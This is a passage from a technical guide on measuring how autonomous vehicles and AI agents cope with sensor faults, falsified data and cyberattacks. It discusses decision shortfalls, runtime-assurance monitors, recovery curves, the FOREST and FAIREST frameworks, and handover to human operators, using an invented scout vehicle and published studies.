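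Building a reference is a lot of work, so testers may prefer to compare the system only with its own healthy runs. They can measure how much reward (the running score it tries to maximise) the system loses, or count how often its decisions change. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos used both measures in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) to test a software agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. They falsified the agent's data but did not alter the grid itself.

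The false data came from three programs. One made random errors like those of failing meters. Another shifted readings by up to 10 per cent to make the agent's best action look worse. The third had learned by trial and reward when and where false data would do the most harm. The researchers averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps each.

When the random program had an 80 per cent chance of adding an error at each step, the agent changed 27 decisions per 1,000 steps. Its total reward mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal except at the highest error rate. Against the program that had learned to attack, it changed about twice as many decisions, 53 per 1,000, but its reward fell below 30 per cent. Tjhay and colleagues also scored how similar each new action was to the one it replaced, with 1 for identical actions. The average was 0.004 for random errors and 0.025 for learned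 attacks, so the more harmful changes were closer to the original actions. Neither the number of changes nor their size is a good measure of the harm they do.

Testers should also copy the study's measure of reward per action. It fell clearly under random errors because the agent took more actions to earn about the same reward. The scout's equivalent would be needless detours that use up the battery without lowering the mission score.

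The loss of reward is easier to interpret in this experiment than it would be for a damaged vehicle. The grid was undamaged and the agent kept all its means of control, so the whole loss came from false data and the way the agent handled them. If a storm had also brought down a power line, some of the loss would have come from reduced capability, and the measure could not have separated that part from the rest.

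Counting changed decisions works tolerably well for the same reason. When the real situation is unchanged, the right action stays the same, so any changed decision is suspicious. But damage to the machine itself often changes the right action. When the scout loses its rear motor, it should head for the nearer ridge because it can no longer reach the hilltop in time. If the software still heads for the hilltop, the mission fails, but a count of changed decisions doesn't detect the error.

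Suppose the damage changes the right choice at 30 of 100 decision points. One version of the software changes none of its decisions, so it is right at 70 points. Another changes 28 decisions, 25 correctly and 3 that it should have kept, so it is right at 92. The first version is worse, but it looks perfectly robust if testers measure how often decisions change. Testers should instead count how often decisions agree with the reference, and accept any other choice that leads to an equally good result. They should also compare decisions made from the same saved moment, because two runs face different situations after they first differ, and later decisions may then differ for good reasons.

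### Aborts and broken constraints

A scout that stops safely and one that drives into a minefield count as equal failures in the mission score. Two versions of the software can therefore have the same decision shortfall even if one fails much more dangerously than the other.

| Outcome of 100 runs with silently wrong navigation (invented) | Informed reference | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
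| Mission completed, no constraint broken | 75 | 54 | 54 |
| Correct abort | 24 | 17 | 4 |
| Needless abort | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Constraint broken | 1 | 14 | 40 |
| Arrived too late | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Both versions score 0.54. Version A often gives up too early, while version B rarely gives up, and it enters the forbidden field in 40 runs.

To judge an abort, the team restarts the simulation several times from the moment the scout gave up, with the reference in control. If the reference can usually finish from there with an acceptably small risk of breaking a constraint, the abort was needless. Someone with authority over the mission has to define "usually" and "acceptably small" before the test. An abort can be correct at that moment and still result from an earlier mistake, such as entering a gully with one way out, so the team should repeat the check from the moment the fault began.

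The team also has to check that the scout reached a safe state after each abort. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* treats a safe stop as a proper ending. Its theory predicts that every run with a sufficiently capable planner will end in either a verified success or a "certified hold". It also predicts that the robot will never take a hazardous action, but this assumes sound observations, so it would not cover a scout with a drifting receiver.

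The proportion of faulty runs in a test also affects how trustworthy the aborts appear. Porter and colleagues show this for a mine detector, and their error rates can be applied to aborts. Suppose a scout aborts in 99 of 100 runs in which it should, and in 5 of 100 in which it should not. In a test with equal numbers of both, 95 per cent of its aborts are correct. If it should abort in only one mission in a hundred, about 17 per cent are correct, and the patrol will soon learn to ignore its aborts.

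### Severity curves

A score at one level of damage says little about the next level. A severity curve plots the mission score against the size of the degradation, and it is most useful with the reference's score on the same axes. For the scout's drifting receiver, it might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Drift (metres every ten seconds) | Informed reference | Scout's software | Decision shortfall |
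|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The reference's score levels off because it stops using the receiver once the possible error is too large for the receiver to be helpful. The software does worst at a drift of 3 metres, which is fast enough to ruin the route but slow enough to pass the plausibility check. Testing only at 0.1 and 100 metres would have missed the problem. If the programme can tolerate a shortfall of 0.10, the next runs belong between 0.1 and 1 metre, where the shortfall rises above that limit, and between 3 and 10 metres, where it drops back below.

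Costello and Xu looked for a limit of this kind for an autonomous aircraft in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (*Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*, 2021). They simulated an aircraft that combines several sensors to track a threatening aircraft, in a scenario where only sensor accuracy affected its picture of the situation. They degraded the sensors in a planned set of runs and derived equations that predict how far the combined track lies from the threat's real position. Experts chose the error at which the track was no longer good enough for a decision now reserved for a qualified pilot. The result was two inequalities that a designer or certification official can check.

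The approach turns a vague requirement, that the aircraft should know what is going on around it, into a number. But the curve measures the quality of the aircraft's information, and the limit comes from expert opinion, so neither shows how well any particular software decides with that information. Depending on how well the software handles poor data, its decisions could start to fail before or after the limit is reached.

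According to *Refining autonomous vehicle situational awareness due to varying sensor error* (2024), the earlier work also assumed that the error in each sensor was known and not random. Damaged sensors rarely meet either assumption. In *Using Sensor Errors to Define Autonomous System Situational Awareness*, Costello, Jaramillo Cienfuegos and Xu acknowledge that their simulation may not match reality. They argue that if testers could define when an uncrewed aircraft knows enough, experts would let it make decisions now reserved for people.

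Costello and Xu take their model from the way test pilots rate aircraft. On the widely used Cooper–Harper scale, a pilot answers a series of fairly unambiguous questions to reach a rating from 1 to 10, which turns an opinion about handling into a number engineers can use. The United States Navy has a similar scale for confidence in automated carrier landings and requires a rating of 3 or better. A team testing an autonomous helicopter borrowed that scale, and the helicopter got a 5 when it flew dangerously close to trees and a 6 when the safety pilot had to stop it from flying into some. Experts could rate the scout's decisions on a similar scale, which would make their ratings easier to compare.

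### Finding the step that went wrong

The decision shortfall gives the size of the problem but not its place. To find the place, testers use the logs of internal processing that cognitive instrumentation provides. Sparrow and colleagues describe what to compare at each step of the cycle:

- For perception, testers compare the software's description of its surroundings with the description that its designers would consider correct, given what the sensors delivered.
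- For reasoning, they compare its conclusions with the true situation, as far as the choice of action depends on it.
- For selection, they ask whether the chosen action served the mission. A bad choice is one that conflicts with the mission's goals although the software's picture was complete and correct.

Sparrow and colleagues apply this to a fatal accident in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian at night. The car might have taken her for a plastic bag, which would be an error of perception. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which would be an error of reasoning. Or it might have recognised the danger and left the response to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. The collision would look the same from outside in all three cases. They wrote before investigators had finished, so they offer these explanations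 only as possibilities.

Logs alone may not show which error mattered, because one error usually leads to others. In simulation, the team can test this by correcting one step at a time. It restarts the run just before the scout turned towards the forbidden field and replaces the software's position estimate with the true position. If the scout then stays on the track, the route rules were sound and the error came from an earlier step. The team next restores the false position but adds a warning that the receiver and the inertial sensor disagree. If the scout now slows down and stays on the track, it can respond to the conflict but had failed to detect it, which is an error of reasoning. If it still turns, its rules for handling the warning are also faulty.

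*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) automates part of this work for agents that navigate by camera and written instructions. It checks perception, memory, planning and decision separately. An expert model supplies the correct perception and route, while the decision check tests only whether the agent carried out its own earlier plan. An agent that follows a bad plan therefore fails the planning check and passes the decision check, as it should. However, the planning check compares the agent's route with the expert's, so it could penalise a different route that is just as good. If the agent is a damaged scout, the expert also has to plan for a vehicle with that damage, or the check will count every sensible detour as an error.

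A system's picture of its situation can be accurate but incomplete, and that needs a different repair from a wrong picture. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that judges how to brake from the grip of its wheels. The grip reading may be accurate, but on an icy road the car might also need the temperature. Better software could not make up for the missing reading, so the car might need another sensor. In the scout's results, a gap like this would show up in the 0.09 for missing information.

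If a system has too little time to perceive its surroundings, the resulting error can look like a bad choice. The helicopter that flew too close to trees seemed to have a problem with route planning. The test team made it wait before moving, so that its processors had longer to build a picture of the area around it, and Costello and Xu report that the planning problems did not return. This evidence is only suggestive, since the change came late in the programme.

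All of these comparisons need a record of what was really there. Porter and colleagues find that testers often fail to record this well enough, especially in operational tests that last for days. The scout's team needs an independent tracker on the vehicle and a survey of the ditches, because the drifting receiver cannot measure its own error. According to the Department of Defense, such instrumentation needs specialised engineering, adds complexity and has few ready-made tools.

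### Scoring the safety monitor separately

Many autonomous vehicles carry a second decision-maker, a runtime-assurance monitor that can take control from the main software. The Department of Defense describes it as a predictable wrapper around software that may be unpredictable and complex. Testers can keep the same monitor when they change the software it wraps. But the monitor uses computing power, needs its own testing, and depends on a safety boundary that is hard to define and to check in real time.

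If the team scores only the final outcome, the software gets credit for the monitor's rescues. Suppose the team adds a monitor to version A of the scout's software. The monitor has its own source of position and halts the vehicle near the forbidden field. In 100 runs with the drift, it halts 15. Replaying those 15 in simulation without the monitor shows that 11 would have ended in the field and 4 would have succeeded. Broken constraints fall from 14 to 3, and the mission score falls from 0.54 to 0.50. The vehicle is much safer, but its software makes the same bad decisions as before. The team should report the scores with and without the monitor, the number of interventions, and how many of them were needless. If the monitor will go into service, the team should run the reference with it too.

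A monitor can also check for the wrong problem. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied commands that are safe for the vehicle at that moment but make the mission impossible. They gave a simulated car a mission with checkpoints, restricted areas and limited fuel, then injected commands that skipped a checkpoint, led into a restricted area or wasted too much fuel. They tested each monitor on the same 108 faulty missions.

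| Monitor | Missions completed | Faults detected | Restricted area entered | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Vehicle safety only, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Vehicle safety only, with a backup controller | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

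The monitors that checked only the vehicle's safety detected none of the mission faults, because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near a collision. The one that checked mission rules in the present state detected 41 per cent of the faults but didn't increase the number of missions completed, because it often acted when the mission was already very hard to save. Only the monitor that predicted how each command would affect both the vehicle and the mission clearly improved the results. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about nine percentage points either way, so the improvement is well beyond chance.

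Detection rates can mislead even for that monitor. When it looked only one step ahead, it detected 97 per cent of future problems, but the system completed just 52 per cent of missions and fell back 17 times per run. When it looked eight steps ahead, it detected 75 per cent of problems and the system completed 73 per cent of missions. Tsai and Hariri also checked how often the monitor rejected good commands when there was no fault. The rate rose from 1 per cent at one step to 11 per cent at six, then fell to 2 per cent at eight. Every success rate in that check is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting, so these rates are weak evidence.

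A small additional trial shows why systems should be scored both with and without the monitor. On its own, a learned driving program completed 28 per cent of its 36 faulty missions, compared with 44 per cent of 108 for the rule-based planner. With the full monitor, each completed 75 per cent of 36 faulty missions. A buyer who saw only the monitored scores might think the two equally good at making decisions.

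Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the full monitor. The monitor triggered the fallback in all 30, but slowing down and keeping to the lane was not enough, often because traffic was dense. In nine of them, the monitor also detected the problem late or not at all. A better detector might have helped in those nine, but the others mostly needed a better fallback, so testers should record separately whether the monitor detected the problem and whether the fallback worked.

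The study falsified the car's commands but not its position data. If the scout's monitor took its position from the drifting receiver, it would wrongly predict that the scout would stay safely on the track, and would allow the turn into the field. During a live test, the team can prevent this by connecting the monitor to an independent tracker. If the scout will not carry that tracker in service, the team also needs simulated runs in which the monitor has only the scout's own signals.

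## Measuring detection, response and recovery over time

A mission score gives one result per run, so a scout that detects a drifting receiver after ten seconds scores the same as one that detects it after five minutes and barely stays on the track. To tell them apart, testers record performance throughout the run and plot it against time. After a disturbance, the curve typically falls, stays low for a while and then climbs, though not always to its old level.

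Suppose the invented scout is climbing at its normal 2 metres a second when its receiver starts to drift by a metre every ten seconds. After 80 seconds its software flags a conflict between the receiver and the inertial sensor, and ten seconds later the scout stops. It works out its position again from the camera and the map, and at 140 seconds it drives on at 1.5 metres a second. If performance is speed as a share of normal speed, the curve is at 1 for the first 90 seconds, 0 for the next 50 seconds and 0.75 after that.

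| Quantity | How testers obtain it | Invented scout |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the fall | Normal level minus lowest level | 1.00 |
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to the first sign in the log that the software has noticed it | 80 seconds |
| Time to respond | From detection to the first action that limits the harm | 10 seconds |
| Time to recover | From the start of the fault until performance is acceptable again and stays so (the patrol accepts 0.70) | 140 seconds |
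| Final level | The level at which the curve settles | 0.75 |
| Normalised area under the curve | Average level over a fixed period, divided by the normal level | 0.70 over the first five minutes |

The detection time comes from the logs, because the speed curve doesn't fall when the drift begins, only when the scout decides to stop. A scout that never noticed the drift would keep its speed and score a perfect 1.00 while heading for the forbidden field. Speed is therefore a bad measure of performance under a silent fault. The team should count only progress inside the permitted corridor and plot the true position error as a second curve.

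Whether 80 seconds is fast depends on how soon the fault does harm. If the scout needs to know its position to within 10 metres, a drift of one metre every ten seconds gives it 100 seconds before the error is too large, so it stopped with ten seconds to spare. A drift ten times as fast would give it only ten seconds. Testers should compare detection and response times with the time the fault takes to do harm. They should also report the rate of false alarms in healthy runs alongside these times, since a more sensitive alarm will nearly always be quicker.

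A mean recovery time covers only the runs that recover. If 60 of 100 runs recover in two minutes on average and the other 40 never do, the reported mean is still two minutes. Software that recovers only from easy cases can therefore look faster than software that also recovers from some hard ones. Reporting the share of all runs that recover within a stated time, such as five minutes, avoids this problem.

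The final level also needs to be compared with how much recovery was possible. A scout with one dead motor cannot climb at more than half speed, so 0.5 may be the highest final level it can reach. The curve of the reference decision-maker, whose mission score is used to calculate the decision shortfall, provides that comparison.

### What the area hides

The area under the curve is popular because it reduces a whole run to one number, but very different responses can produce the same number. Take two invented systems. System A runs at 1.0 for 10 minutes, drops to 0.4 for 5, climbs evenly to 0.8 over the next 10 and stays there for 15. System B runs at 1.0 for 10 minutes and at two-thirds for 30. Over the 40 minutes,

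$$\frac{10 + 2 + 6 + 12}{40} = 0.75 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{10 + 20}{40} = 0.75 \quad \text{for B}.$$

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Area over 40 minutes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Area over 70 minutes | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Depth of the fall | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Time below 0.6, in the first 40 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| Time below 0.7, in the first 40 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
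| Final level | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If both systems stay at their final levels for another half-hour, A scores higher, so a tester who is free to choose the length of the run can choose which system wins. The scores also depend on when the measurement starts. Both systems score 0.67 if it starts at the disturbance, and both would score 0.89 if it included an hour of healthy running beforehand instead of ten minutes. The plan should therefore fix the start and end of the measurement before anyone sees a curve, and the sensible end is the time by which the mission needs its result.

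Which system is better depends on the mission. If a video feed is useless below 0.6, A has no usable video for ten minutes, long enough for a convoy to pass unseen, while B's feed stays usable throughout. If the mission needs at least 0.7, B fails from the disturbance onwards, while A is usable again after 12.5 minutes.

Software can calculate most of these quantities from a recorded curve. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a free tool that reports the area, the time below a threshold, the lowest level, the speed of recovery and the level afterwards. Some of these measures depend on where each dip begins and ends, which the tool can determine by any of three automatic methods. The choice of method affected the results when the paper compared four programs that classify gases in a pipeline as the sensors age, to see whether each program coped better with each successive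 dip. One method found several dips for the self-adapting program, but another found only one, so there was no improvement to calculate.

More worryingly, the program that scored highest for improvement under both methods was the one that never adapted, and its accuracy was below 80 per cent throughout. So a system that starts badly can score well on a measure of improvement over time. For the scout, the team does not have to guess when a dip starts, because it knows when it injected the fault. It still has to define the end of the dip in advance, for example as 30 consecutive seconds above the acceptable level.

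### A truck under cyberattack

Resilience papers had discussed the area measure for years, but Army researchers knew of no earlier experiment that had tested it on cyberattacks. Weisman, Kott and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience*, built a test bed around a simulated cargo truck. A Toyota test kit supplied real electronic control units, the small computers that manage parts of a vehicle. A game engine simulated the rest of the truck and a course of about 151 kilometres. Software from the Army Research Laboratory carried messages between the control units and the game engine, and could alter, drop or insert them.

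The team simulated malware in three control units. One attack kept the cooling fan running constantly, which drained engine power. Another made the suspension unit falsely report that the truck was tilting, which forced the truck into a safe mode with fewer gears. The third attack made the main engine unit behave erratically. The defence reinstalled a unit's software while the truck kept moving. The truck cannot run without an engine unit, so a backup took over during the reinstall. The team gave the backup a different design so that the same attack would not disable both, and accepted that the engine would perform worse as a result.

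Each run lasted about 15 minutes. The team combined three trucks, four cargo weights and five kinds of terrain with the three attacks and a healthy baseline, and ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 7,200 runs. Small random changes in the driver's target speed made the 30 runs differ. The team paired each attack run with a healthy run that had the same random changes, so dividing one curve by the other largely cancelled out the effects of road and driver.

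Weisman and colleagues summarise each attack with the ratio

$$\text{resilience ratio} = \frac{\text{area under the curve with the attack}}{\text{area under the curve without it}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the attack did no harm, and 0 means that it stopped all useful work. The division makes different vehicles comparable. A truck half as heavy travels about twice as far per litre, so the same proportional loss would look twice as large in kilometres per litre. The results made physical sense. Under the suspension attack, the medium truck lost little fuel efficiency on flat roads and more on hills, where heavy cargo increased the loss. The fan attack did more harm to lightly loaded trucks, because the fan's extra power demand was larger relative to what they otherwise needed.

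To separate damage from recovery, the team also fitted an equation. Let $F$ be performance as a share of normal, $M$ the effectiveness of the malware and $B$ the effectiveness of everything that resists it. Then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -MF + B(1-F).$$

The malware removes a fixed proportion of the remaining performance per second, and the defence restores a fixed proportion of what is missing. Performance settles where the two cancel out, at

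$$F_\infty = \frac{B}{M+B}.$$

In the worked example, the fit gave $M = 0.0019$ and $B = 0.0222$, so the truck's fuel efficiency should settle at $0.0222/0.0241$, or about 92 per cent of normal. The gap to that level halves every 29 seconds. Once the malware stops, $M$ is zero and the remaining loss halves every 31 seconds. If both values were ten times as large, efficiency would reach the same level ten times as fast. The fitted values let us measure the level and the speed separately, whereas the area combines them.

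It isn't clear which truck the example describes. The chart's heading is for a medium truck on a flat road under the suspension attack, but the caption is for a heavy truck on a descent under the engine attack.

The method has several limits as a test of a vehicle like the scout. A simple program drove the truck along fixed waypoints at a target speed, so the experiment measured how well the truck kept working, not how well it made decisions. The experiment also deliberately ruled out help by radio. Much of $B$ came from the machinery. In the engine attack on the heavy truck, $B$ was at least ten times $M$, which Weisman and colleagues attribute largely to the truck's physical resilience. A high $B$ is therefore weak evidence of good defensive software unless the team repeats the runs with that software switched off.

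The equation also leaves out two important problems in autonomous vehicles. It assumes that performance never falls below zero, which excludes a hijacked machine that works against its own mission. It also ignores the harm done by false alarms, because when performance is normal, $1-F$ is zero and the defence has no effect. A false alarm may make a real scout stop on an open slope.

Smoothing also removed detail. The team replaced each reading with the median of the surrounding 72 seconds, because the cooling fan switched on and off in a 72-second rhythm. This is reasonable for measuring fuel efficiency, but it removes any isolated dip shorter than 36 seconds, and a vehicle can crash in that time. The team then averaged the 30 runs in each condition. If half the runs recover fully and half not at all, the average shows a partial recovery that didn't happen in any run, so testers should also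 plot the individual curves.

Weisman and colleagues calculated the resilience ratio using only the areas from the time the attack was active, so their ratio mostly measures resistance to an attack. A truck that recovered quickly afterwards could score the same as one that took an hour to recover.

### Equal success at different cost

Recovery can also use a lot of resources without being slow. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared ten methods of controlling a household robot on 400 simulated tasks, such as finding and moving objects. Most of the methods rely on a language model to plan. The researchers disturbed the robot's surroundings, the objects and the wording of its instructions.

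Their measure of recovery cost covers the period from when a run departs from its normal course until it is acceptable again. It adds up the extra planning, extra movement, and extra risk or lost progress, compared with undisturbed runs at a similar stage. It then divides the total by the work that normally remains at that point, so that early and late disturbances can be compared.

Two methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed nearly the same share of their tasks (56.3 and 55.8 per cent), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. Reflexion therefore needed almost five times as much extra effort to get back on course, a difference that success rates alone would miss. On a battery-powered vehicle, that much extra effort could leave too little charge to return.

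A low recovery cost is not always good. The method with the lowest, ReAct at 6.5, completed only 38.5 per cent of tasks. Its cost may be low because a robot that gives up early does little recovery. CoPAL's low recovery cost did not make it faster than Reflexion either, as it took 4,846 simulated steps overall against Reflexion's 4,390.

The study also measured how severe a disturbance each method could withstand before its work became unacceptable, on a scale from 0 to 1. CoPAL reached 0.85, while AgentEvolver, which had a fairly low recovery cost of 19.2, reached only 0.21. Improving one property often harmed another. For example, a change that helped robots cope with severe disturbances raised completion from 83 to 92 per cent in the test, but increased the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

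The result supports reporting effort alongside success, but it is weaker evidence for ranking the methods. All runs took place in simulation, none of the disturbances imitated gunfire or a cyberattack, and some of the measurements depend on a language model's judgement of the robot's progress. For the scout, the team can use simpler measures, such as the extra energy, distance and computing time it needs between the fault and recovery, compared with a healthy run over the same stretch.

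### FOREST, step by step

Engineers can see from a slow or costly recovery that something is wrong, but not which step to repair. The Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) splits the response into seven elements that testers can examine separately. It comes from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university network that does research for the Department of Defense. The project set out to develop measures for resilience to cyberattack, but its main findings also apply to other kinds of harm, according to SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021).

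FOREST assumes that an attack has already succeeded. It relies on a sentinel, a separate and better-protected monitor that can reconfigure the system. The sentinel chooses among resilience modes, other ways of doing the same job, preferably with different equipment. Beling and colleagues list what testers should consider for each element. The examples in the last column apply their list to the invented scout and its drifting receiver.

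| Element | What testers measure | Example for the invented scout |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Speed and accuracy of detection | It flags the drift in 45 of 50 runs |
| Isolation | Accuracy of the automatic diagnosis, and whether further checks are worth the delay | It blames the receiver and not the inertial sensor, and a further check takes 20 seconds |
| Options | Number of resilience modes for each loss scenario | Two: camera with map, or inertial sensor alone |
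| Evaluation | Whether each mode is technically available, and how operators rate its usability and the visibility of its failures | Camera mode works by day only, and the patrol can see when it stops working |
| Confidence | Self-tests, training, and consistency of operators' choices and timing | Given the same warning on two days, the patrol picks the same mode |
| Readiness | Availability of each mode in operation, and whether the mission can survive and adapt with it | Share of the route with enough landmarks, and the mission score in camera mode |
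| Execution | Share of modes tested under emulated losses, and stability of the system in each mode | Both modes have run under the drift, and the scout does not flip between them |

A system can score well on some of the measures without being resilient. Sensing accuracy is the share of emulated losses that the system senses, so a system that constantly raises an alarm gets a perfect score. The count of options has a similar weakness. A scout with three alternatives that all need the camera has none when the camera mast breaks. The team should count only the modes that still work under the fault in question.

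Looking at the elements together shows how good individual scores can add up to a poor response. Suppose the scout senses the drift in 90 per cent of runs, blames the right part in 80 per cent of those, has a usable mode in 95 per cent of the cases that remain, and switches to it successfully in 90 per cent of those. The whole response works in

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.62$$

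of runs. Diagnosis loses the most, so the engineers should start there. The calculation holds only if the team measures each rate among the runs that got through the previous step. To measure a late step often enough, the team can also start it directly, for instance by telling the software which part has failed.

Weisman and colleagues regard FOREST as essentially a qualitative assessment by experts, since it allows for tests but doesn't prescribe them. They are partly right, because testers decide which values are good enough and operators' ratings of usability are opinions, but several of the measures are counts and times. FOREST also has little record of practical use. The published case study, by McDermott, Clifford and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II*, deals with a fictional system called Silverfish. SERC's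 *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience* (2022) called measures of resilience and the tools for designing it immature, and described a plan to apply FOREST to an existing defence programme.

FOREST and the performance curve are best used together, because the curve shows how far mission performance fell and for how long, while FOREST shows which step caused the delay.

### FAIREST and systems that learn

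AI adds a problem that FOREST was not designed for. A scout can replace a drifting receiver with another source of position, but engineers may need weeks to retrain a damaged recogniser, and the vehicle has to cope in the meantime. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), or FAIREST, extends FOREST to AI systems. It has nine elements in three phases: planning for resilience, the response, and teamwork between people and AI. The elements form a network, so testers can return to an earlier one when a later one reveals a problem.

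A later summary, SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), lists eight testable requirements: detecting degradation, attributing it to a root cause, responding, evaluating the response, operator confidence, operator readiness, assurance of execution, and retesting. Most of them closely match FOREST's elements. The clearest addition is retesting, which matters for AI because retraining a recogniser to stop mistaking ditches for shadows may also change how it classifies rocks.

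FAIREST calls disturbances catalysts and divides them into adversarial and non-adversarial ones. Poisoned training data would be adversarial. Data drift, in which conditions gradually change from those in the training data, is usually non-adversarial. SERC calls the taxonomy a first version and intends it as input for designing experiments and assessing risks. The adversarial and non-adversarial groups match the distinction between attack and accident that the scout's team already makes in its list of degradations.

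SERC demonstrated the framework on a simulated minefield that several agents had to cross in reduced visibility. Agents using a strategy based on FAIREST hit fewer mines than those in the degraded model. SERC's two summaries omit the number of mines, agents and runs, and the size of the difference, so the result shows little more than that the method can be applied. The comparison would also need the share of agents that got across and the time they took, because a group that stayed put when visibility was poor would hit no mines.

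Poor visibility is a natural disturbance, and SERC lists modelling cyberattacks and choosing threshold values as future work. FAIREST currently gives testers a well-organised set of things to measure, but they still have to decide how quickly the scout must detect that its recogniser has gone wrong.

### Handing control to a person

Both frameworks include the operator because many systems respond to trouble by calling for help. The response time then includes the radio delay and the time the person takes to notice the warning and decide what to do. Suppose the invented scout's warning takes 2 seconds to arrive, the patrol notices it 25 seconds later, takes 15 more to decide, and sends an order that takes another 2 to arrive. The total is 44 seconds, in which the scout would have travelled 88 metres at full speed. The team should record each time and test what the vehicle does while it waits.

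The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends a limited, cautious fallback that returns control to the operator as soon as the connection or the system's confidence recovers. The caution is sensible, but an immediate handover may be too early. If the scout's radio works for five seconds in every thirty behind a ridge, and the patrol needs twenty seconds to understand the situation, control would repeatedly pass to people who cannot yet use it. Testers should include this intermittent link, and should count a handover as complete only when the person has shown that they know what they are taking over, for instance by repeating the vehicle's position and problem.

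One of the few experiments designed for this problem, described in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018), used simulated drones. The paper reports from earlier work that operators without special preparation could not respond to a cyberattack in time or reliably choose a good remedy. In the planned missions, a pilot uses one or two small drones, which can fly for an hour, to search enemy territory for wounded troops. Hidden malware changes the drone's waypoints and may also falsify the pilot's display to conceal the detour.

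A sentinel warns the pilot and offers remedies, such as reloading the flight plan, replacing the navigation module or steering by hand. The pilot can also land the drone, call in another, abort, or ignore the warning. For some remedies, the sentinel predicts what share of the drone's functions will work afterwards and how many minutes the repair will take, each with a margin of error. With little battery left, the pilot may have to choose between, say, having 95 per cent of functions working in eight minutes and 70 per cent in two. Pilots can check a repair before they trust it, which raises their confidence but takes time.

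The plan had 12 scenarios: three attacks with a warning, three attacks without one, three false warnings and three uneventful missions. This is a good design for measuring human detection because it catches both pilots who obey every warning and pilots who notice nothing without one. But half of the missions included an attack. Pilots who expect attacks that often will probably be more alert than pilots who have never seen one, so detection times from such a test are likely to be too short.

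The 12 scenarios also had to cover ten factors, including terrain, battery level and distance from home. Twelve scenarios are enough to estimate the average effect of each factor, but not to cleanly separate effects that depend on two factors at once. The value of a warning is one such effect, because it depends on whether there is an attack.

SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the experiment, in which researchers recruited pilots at the Air Force Institute of Technology, explained the sentinel and the possible attacks to them, and recorded which remedies and checks they chose. After each mission, the pilots described their reasoning and rated their confidence. The researchers expected pilots with a sentinel to choose better remedies than either pilots alone or the machine alone. This remains a hypothesis, because SERC's summary doesn't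 include the number of pilots, response times or scores. According to the summary, the gap between a simulator and a real control station could also invalidate the findings unless experimenters control how immersive and complex the simulation is.

The scout's team can copy the structure and add the missing numbers. In runs with a silent fault and no warning, it should measure how many patrols notice the fault and how long after the fault starts they notice it. In runs with a warning, it should measure the time from the warning to a useful order. It should also compare how confident patrols are with how often they are right. If patrols say they are 90 per cent sure of their choices but are right only 60 per cent of the time, they need better training or a clearer display. A patrol that is right 90 per cent of the time but only 60 per cent sure may lose time it needs by checking a repair that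 already works.

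## Deciding how many runs to make and where to search

The invented scout's team has 131 states on its list and several things to measure in each, so it has to decide how to use a limited number of runs. It uses some runs to estimate performance, by fixing a scenario, drawing missions from it at random and counting how often the scout succeeds. It uses other runs to look for failures, choosing each one because the scout seems likely to go wrong there.

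When a program searches for failures, the share of runs that fail depends mostly on how good the program is at finding them, so it does not measure the system's failure rate. Suppose a search program tries 500 simulated missions with a drifting receiver, and the scout enters the forbidden field in 200 of them, or 40 per cent. With the same scout, a better program might reach 70 per cent and a worse one 5 per cent. A search that finds no failures is equally hard to interpret, because the program may have looked in the wrong places.

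A single failure can also be a fluke. The scout might fail in that situation every time, or once in twenty tries. The team should treat each situation where it finds a failure as a new scenario and make fresh random runs in it. The original run doesn't count towards the new score, because the team selected it for having failed.

### How precise a mission score is

In the invented test, the scout completed 90 of 100 missions when intact and 54 of 100 with silently wrong navigation. Another 100 missions from the same scenario would give slightly different counts. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes, $n$ the number of runs and $z = 1.96$, it is

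$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

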